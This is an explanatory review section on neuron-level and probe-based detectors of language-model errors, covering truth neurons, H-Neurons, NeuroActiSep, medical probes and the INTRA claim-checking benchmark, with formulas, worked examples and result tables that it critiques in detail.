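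## Detectors built from labelled answers in newer models

Searching for the neurons linked to a single fact requires knowing the correct answer, and the neurons found often change when the fact is reworded. Since 2025, most researchers looking for neurons linked to truth or error have stopped searching fact by fact. Instead, they label many answers as right or wrong and choose neurons that distinguish the two groups regardless of subject. Nearly all the resulting detectors predict errors in the model's own answers. The leading methods for judging statements supplied to a model use its whole internal state rather than chosen neurons.

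### Neurons that favour the right option

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, still use integrated gradients, but they compare two attribution scores for each neuron. They give a model a TruthfulQA question with one right and one wrong answer, labelled A and B in random order. They then calculate how much the neuron contributes to the probability of each letter:

difference = score for the right option − score for the wrong option

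Here are three neurons with invented scores:

| Neuron | Right option | Wrong option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.11 |
| C | −0.04 | 0.07 | −0.11 |

A search that scored neurons only by their support for the right answer would rank neuron A first, although it supports both options almost equally. Subtracting each neuron's support for the wrong answer puts neuron B first. A neuron that only favours the letter A then scores about zero on average, because the right answer has that letter about half the time.

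Li and colleagues use only questions that the model answers correctly. They keep neurons with a large difference on at least 40% of these questions, then use separate questions to test whether the average difference is above zero. They search attention units as well as feed-forward neurons.

To see whether the neurons matter, the researchers set them to zero and measured accuracy on two-choice TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%.

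| Model | Neurons suppressed | TruthfulQA, normal | TruthfulQA, random neurons off | TruthfulQA, truth neurons off | MMLU, normal | MMLU, truth neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67% | 65.91% | 58.59% | 62.10% | 62.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55% | 55.47% | 49.90% | 51.87% | 44.54% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76% | 51.42% | 49.38% | 50.81% | 28.13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15% | 62.10% | 43.31% | 61.29% | 53.85% |
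| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.06% | 58.46% | 50.04% | 45.21% | 44.73% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89% | 61.85% | 49.35% | 58.68% | 55.73% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing 37 neurons cut accuracy by almost 19 percentage points, while suppressing 37 random neurons had no effect. The first 37 therefore influence which option the model outputs.

These neurons may not represent truth, however. Li and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so the right option was always the one that the model preferred. A neuron that strengthens whatever the model prefers, right or wrong, would therefore also have a large positive difference. Testing the neurons on questions that the model gets wrong would separate the two explanations, because only a neuron that represents truth should still favour the right option.

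The MMLU scores also suggest that suppression did wider damage in some models. OLMo-2-7B fell almost to the level of guessing on MMLU but lost only 1.4 points on TruthfulQA. Its TruthfulQA score was already near 50%, so many of the "correct" answers used to select its neurons were probably lucky guesses. Li and colleagues also set a selection threshold by hand for each model, after noticing that high values left too few neurons for suppression to have much effect and low values damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on this tuning.

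Li and colleagues tested an intervention. They did not test whether the neurons' activity differs between true and false statements, so their accuracy figures cannot be compared with those of any detector.

### A sparse classifier for the model's own errors

Gao and colleagues did build a detector, which predicts whether an answer that the model has just written is wrong. They call the neurons it uses H-Neurons, for "hallucination". The method has five steps:

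1. Sample ten answers to each TriviaQA question. Keep 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times.
2. Have another model, GPT-4o, mark the words that contain the answer itself, such as "Dodoma" in "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma".
3. Measure each neuron's contribution at the marked words and, separately, at the other words.
4. Train a classifier to distinguish the marked words of wrong answers from everything else, including the marked words of right answers.
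5. Keep the neurons to which the classifier gives a positive weight.

The contribution is the size of what the neuron adds, relative to the output of its whole layer:

contribution = |activation| × length of the value vector / length of the layer's output

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a value vector of length 0.3, and its layer's output has a length of 12, the neuron contributes 2 × 0.3 / 12 = 0.05.

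The classifier multiplies each contribution by a weight θ, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of error. In training, it minimises

prediction error + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₙ|)

The second term penalises every nonzero weight, so the classifier keeps only the most useful neurons. A larger λ leaves fewer of them. About 160 neurons remained in Mistral-7B (0.035% of the total) and about nine in Llama-3.1-8B (0.002%).

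Gao and colleagues tested the classifier on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Besides trivia, they used biomedical questions from the BioASQ dataset and questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with H-Neurons and, in brackets, with the same number of random neurons.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Invented things |
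|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

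H-Neurons beat random neurons in every comparison but one. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, the classifier was right only 43.1% of the time, less often than a coin toss would be. Gao and colleagues describe the neurons as robust on such questions and do not discuss this result. The fixed cut-off for calling an answer wrong may have been unsuitable for these questions. AUROC, which does not depend on a single cut-off, would have shown whether it was.

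The high scores on questions about invented things may also overstate how well the neurons can be used to detect falsehood. Any confident answer to such a question is wrong, so the "right" answers are presumably refusals. The classifier may only have had to distinguish answers from refusals, which would explain why random neurons in Mistral-7B reached 80.9%.

Nobody has shown that this detector can check statements that the model did not generate. It was trained on errors that the model tends to make, and a statement from elsewhere may contain an error that the model would never make. One could run the model on "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" and apply the classifier to the city's name, but Gao and colleagues did not try this.

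### Which neurons the classifier happens to choose

The penalty has a known weakness when neurons carry the same information. Suppose two neurons always make identical contributions and the classifier needs a total weight of 1. A weight of 1 on the first and 0 on the second gives a penalty of |1| + |0| = 1, and a weight of 0.5 on each gives the same penalty. The choice of weights is therefore arbitrary, and a neuron the classifier leaves out may be just as informative as one it keeps.

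*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* tested whether this happens with H-Neurons. It repeated the search on Gemma-3-4B and its medical version, MedGemma-4B, again to predict errors in the models' own answers. Detection worked, and with four to nine neurons, Gemma's AUROC was 0.811 for trivia, 0.974 for biomedical questions and 0.628 for questions people typed into a search engine.

Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When the researchers resampled the training data, the selection changed, and two selections typically shared between 45% and 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. A penalty on squared weights spreads the weight over similar neurons, because two weights of 0.5 incur a smaller penalty than a single weight of 1. With that penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons were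 still among the top-ranked ones. No neuron was selected for all three datasets.

Suppressing the neurons had little effect on Gemma's answers. Accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. This drop was statistically significant, but suppressing random neurons in the same layers caused a drop more than half as large, to 48.2%.

The paper compares two different quantities when it states that its detection results exceed those of Gao and colleagues. Its gap of 0.311 for trivia is an AUROC of 0.811 minus the 0.5 expected from guessing. The gap of 0.149 it gives for the original study is a difference in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. The new results confirm that the neurons predict errors, but they don't show that the neurons do so better than in the original study.

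### Errors in other subjects

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested how well the method transfers between subjects. They trained classifiers on five models' answers to general trivia, legal questions, financial texts, school science, moral judgments and computer code, then tested each classifier on all six subjects. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a classifier was trained on, but only 0.563 on the others.

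In some cases the signal reversed between tasks. A classifier trained on Nemotron-4B's activity during code tasks had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgments, so activity that went with wrong answers on code tended to go with right answers on moral judgments.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons, but the kind of task may matter as much. Their financial dataset involves classifying the sentiment of a sentence, and their code dataset involves deciding whether a program has a security flaw. Transfer was best between law and science (0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other). They suggest that both fields require structured reasoning, but both datasets also consist of multiple-choice questions. Gao and colleagues' classifiers were still 66% to 76% accurate when moved from trivia to biomedicine, where the questions also require short factual answers.

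Scaling the neurons' activations had no detectable effect on how often the models were wrong. Setting them to zero changed the error rate by only 0.19 percentage points within a subject. The stronger effects that Gao and colleagues found were on a model's willingness to go along with false premises and harmful requests, not on its factual accuracy.

### Choosing neurons before the answer begins

The method in *NeuroActiSep* predicts errors from the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. It compares each neuron's average value before right and before wrong answers:

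score = |average before wrong answers − average before right answers| × length of the value vector

If a neuron averages 0.4 before wrong answers and −0.2 before right ones, and its value vector has a length of 0.5, its score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

In newer models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which has first passed through a function that acts as a gate. The value in the formula is the activation minus the gate's input. This variant worked best for two of the three models tested.

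The researchers used 4,000 right and 4,000 wrong answers to questions from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts, to choose the neurons. They kept about 4,000 neurons in each model, to match the length of the vector that passes between layers. They then trained new classifiers on these neurons with labelled answers from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Only the choice of neurons therefore carries over between datasets, whereas Gao and colleagues transferred the whole trained classifier.

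The table compares the selected neurons with the whole vector after the last layer. Both classifiers are small neural networks.

| Dataset | Model | AUROC, selected neurons | AUROC, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.843 | 0.826 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.833 | 0.839 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.830 | 0.820 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.746 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.701 | 0.709 |
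| TruthfulQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.761 | 0.752 |

The neurons do about as well as the whole vector and better than asking the model whether its answer is correct. Asking the model gave an AUROC of 0.720 to 0.745 on TriviaQA and 0.361 to 0.510 on TruthfulQA.

Random neurons weaken the case for the selection method. On CounterFact, the researchers compared the selected neurons with 50 random sets of the same size, using linear classifiers:

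| Neurons | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The lowest-scoring neurons were almost useless, so the score is somewhat informative. But in all three models, random sets of neurons did slightly better than the top-ranked ones. A likely reason is that many top-ranked neurons carry the same information, while thousands of random ones cover more of what the model computes.

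Choosing neurons by rank helps when a detector can use only a few. The researchers compared top-ranked neurons with random neurons from the same layers, in sets of 4 to 256. On TriviaQA, the top-ranked neurons did better at every set size, especially the smallest, and 16 of them were enough to beat a linear classifier that used the whole last-layer vector. On TruthfulQA, the advantage lasted up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, but there was no advantage in Qwen.

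The same could be true of knowledge neurons, which Chen and colleagues did not compare with random ones in their detection experiments.

### Random neurons in medical models

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. They trained linear probes on three medical models and one general model to predict whether the models had answered medical exam and research questions incorrectly. Each probe used neurons from a single layer at the point where the answer begins.

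Selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50. In sets of about 300, random neurons did about as well. A random set of 500 did better than using all the neurons in the layer, which gave an AUROC of 0.739 to 0.815.

However, the overall scores appear to combine four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B was wrong on 74% of the questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exams, but on only 5% of the automatically generated questions about research papers in PubMedQA. A detector could therefore score well just by recognising which dataset a question came from. The "dataset alone" column shows the AUROC of such a detector, calculated for this report from the published error counts and assuming that every answer in a dataset gets the same score.

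| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone (calculated) | Probe within MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 | 0.661 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 | 0.785 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, a detector that only recognised which dataset an item came from would do almost as well as the best probe. Within MedQA, where this shortcut is unavailable, their probes were only slightly better than guessing. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B did much better than the shortcut and still worked within MedQA, so that model's activity does contain information about errors.

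The shortcut may also help explain why random neurons did so well. The format and topic of a question probably affect neurons throughout a layer, so a detector could identify the dataset from almost any few hundred of them.

Transfer between the datasets was uneven. A BioMistral probe trained on the generated PubMedQA questions had an AUROC of 0.954 on questions of the same kind, 0.737 on the expert-labelled PubMedQA questions, and 0.474 on MedQA.

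Vankadaru and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by changing the activations. Changing the selected neurons had barely more effect than changing random ones (0.012 compared with 0.008 on their measure), and none of the 16 comparisons between targeted changes and controls was statistically significant. They conclude that a model's activity can reveal such errors even when changing the same neurons does not correct them, at least with the methods they tried.

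### A benchmark for given statements

All the detectors above judge text that the model itself wrote. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested methods for judging statements from any source, the task Chen and colleagues had in mind. They compared 18 methods on three models, using 52,668 claims from nine datasets. The claims range from simple sentences about cities to statements that professional fact-checkers had investigated.

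SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) is typical of the simpler methods. It trains a probe on the vector from one middle layer, using statements labelled true or false. Another method requires no training and calculates the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. The model can also judge the claim in words after seeing ten examples, either from memory or with the top five results of a web search.

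Vazhentsev and colleagues' own method, INTRA, combines information from several positions and layers:

1. Present the claim as if the model had written it in reply to the request "Generate true statement".
2. In each layer, average the vectors of all tokens, with learned weights that can give more importance to some tokens than to others.
3. Use a linear classifier to turn each layer's average into a probability that the claim is true.
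4. Put the probabilities on a common scale and combine those from the middle third of the layers.

For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the last step is:

score = β₁₁q(p₁₁) + β₁₂q(p₁₂) + … + β₂₂q(p₂₂) + b

Here p is a layer's probability, q converts it to the common scale, and the training data determine the weights β and the constant b. In "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam", the learned weights from the second step can be larger for the city's name than for "The" or "of". Combining layers 11 to 22 also raised the average AUROC to 0.777, from 0.744 with layer 16 alone.

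The table shows the average AUROC over all nine datasets. The last column is a new calculation that leaves out PopQA, a set of claims about more and less famous people and things, because INTRA and SAPLMA were trained on other claims from it.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Phi-4-mini | Average | Average without PopQA (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.72 |
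| SAPLMA | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.654 | 0.680 | 0.66 |
| Sentence probability | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.664 | 0.688 | 0.68 |
| Verdict in words | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.720 | 0.73 |
| Verdict in words, with web search | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.775 | 0.78 |

INTRA had the highest average of the methods that work without a search, but its lead over asking the model depends on PopQA. On the other eight datasets, INTRA scored slightly higher than asking the model in Llama (0.76 vs. 0.75) but lower in Ministral (0.71 vs. 0.73) and Phi (0.68 vs. 0.70). SAPLMA did worse than sentence probability, which needs no labelled data.

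INTRA took 56 milliseconds per claim, compared with 250 for a verdict in words from memory and 950 for one with a web search. It matched the web-search method's average AUROC, as Vazhentsev and colleagues point out, but only with Llama. GPT-4.1, a larger model, did better than any of these methods when asked for a verdict without a search, with an average AUROC of 0.840.

### Statements with a swapped object

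None of the 18 methods uses individually selected neurons, such as knowledge neurons. Chen and colleagues did not report AUROC, so the table cannot include their scores. But two of the datasets contain statements much like theirs. Cities pairs each city with its own country in one sentence and with a wrong country in another. CounterFact also makes false statements by replacing part of true ones. The table shows AUROC with Llama-3.1-8B.

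| Method | Cities | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.990 | 0.791 |
| SAPLMA | 0.818 | 0.606 |
| Sentence probability | 0.958 | 0.701 |
| Verdict in words | 0.986 | 0.754 |

Sentence probability alone was nearly perfect on Cities in one model, and scored 0.959 and 0.922 in the other two. This result makes the lack of a probability baseline in Chen and colleagues' experiments a more serious problem, because they also chose their wrong objects at random.

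Vazhentsev and colleagues think such template-based datasets have largely stopped being useful as tests, and suspect that researchers have fitted their methods to them over the years. One probe they tested in Llama had an AUROC of 0.999 on Cities, the dataset introduced with that probe, but only 0.563 on claims taken from longer texts.

### Claims in 25 languages

X-Fact, which contains claims in 25 languages with verdicts from professional fact-checkers, was the hardest dataset for most of the methods. Vazhentsev and colleagues used 1,131 of its claims after removing those that were unclear without context.

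| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.571 | 0.587 | 0.583 |
| SAPLMA | 0.550 | 0.609 | 0.568 |
| Sentence probability | 0.535 | 0.478 | 0.458 |
| Average uncertainty about each token | 0.611 | 0.613 | 0.594 |
| Verdict in words | 0.519 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Verdict in words, with web search | 0.733 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Without a search, no method in the table had an AUROC much above 0.6. The best one measures how uncertain the model is about each next token and needs no training. The verdicts in words suffered from refusals, which were as many as 58% of the replies to claims in languages other than English.

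Language is only part of the difficulty. Fact-checkers tend to investigate disputed claims about recent or local events, which a model may have learned little about in any language. INTRA's AUROC with Llama was 0.667 on AVeriTeC, a similar dataset in English. This was higher than on X-Fact but far below the 0.990 on Cities.

The web search raised AUROC to about 0.73 in all three models. The search results could include the fact-checkers' own articles, so some of this gain may come from finding the verdict instead of the evidence. Even so, the methods differed little without a search, which suggests that, for claims like these, a better way of reading the model's activity would not make up for facts the model never learned.
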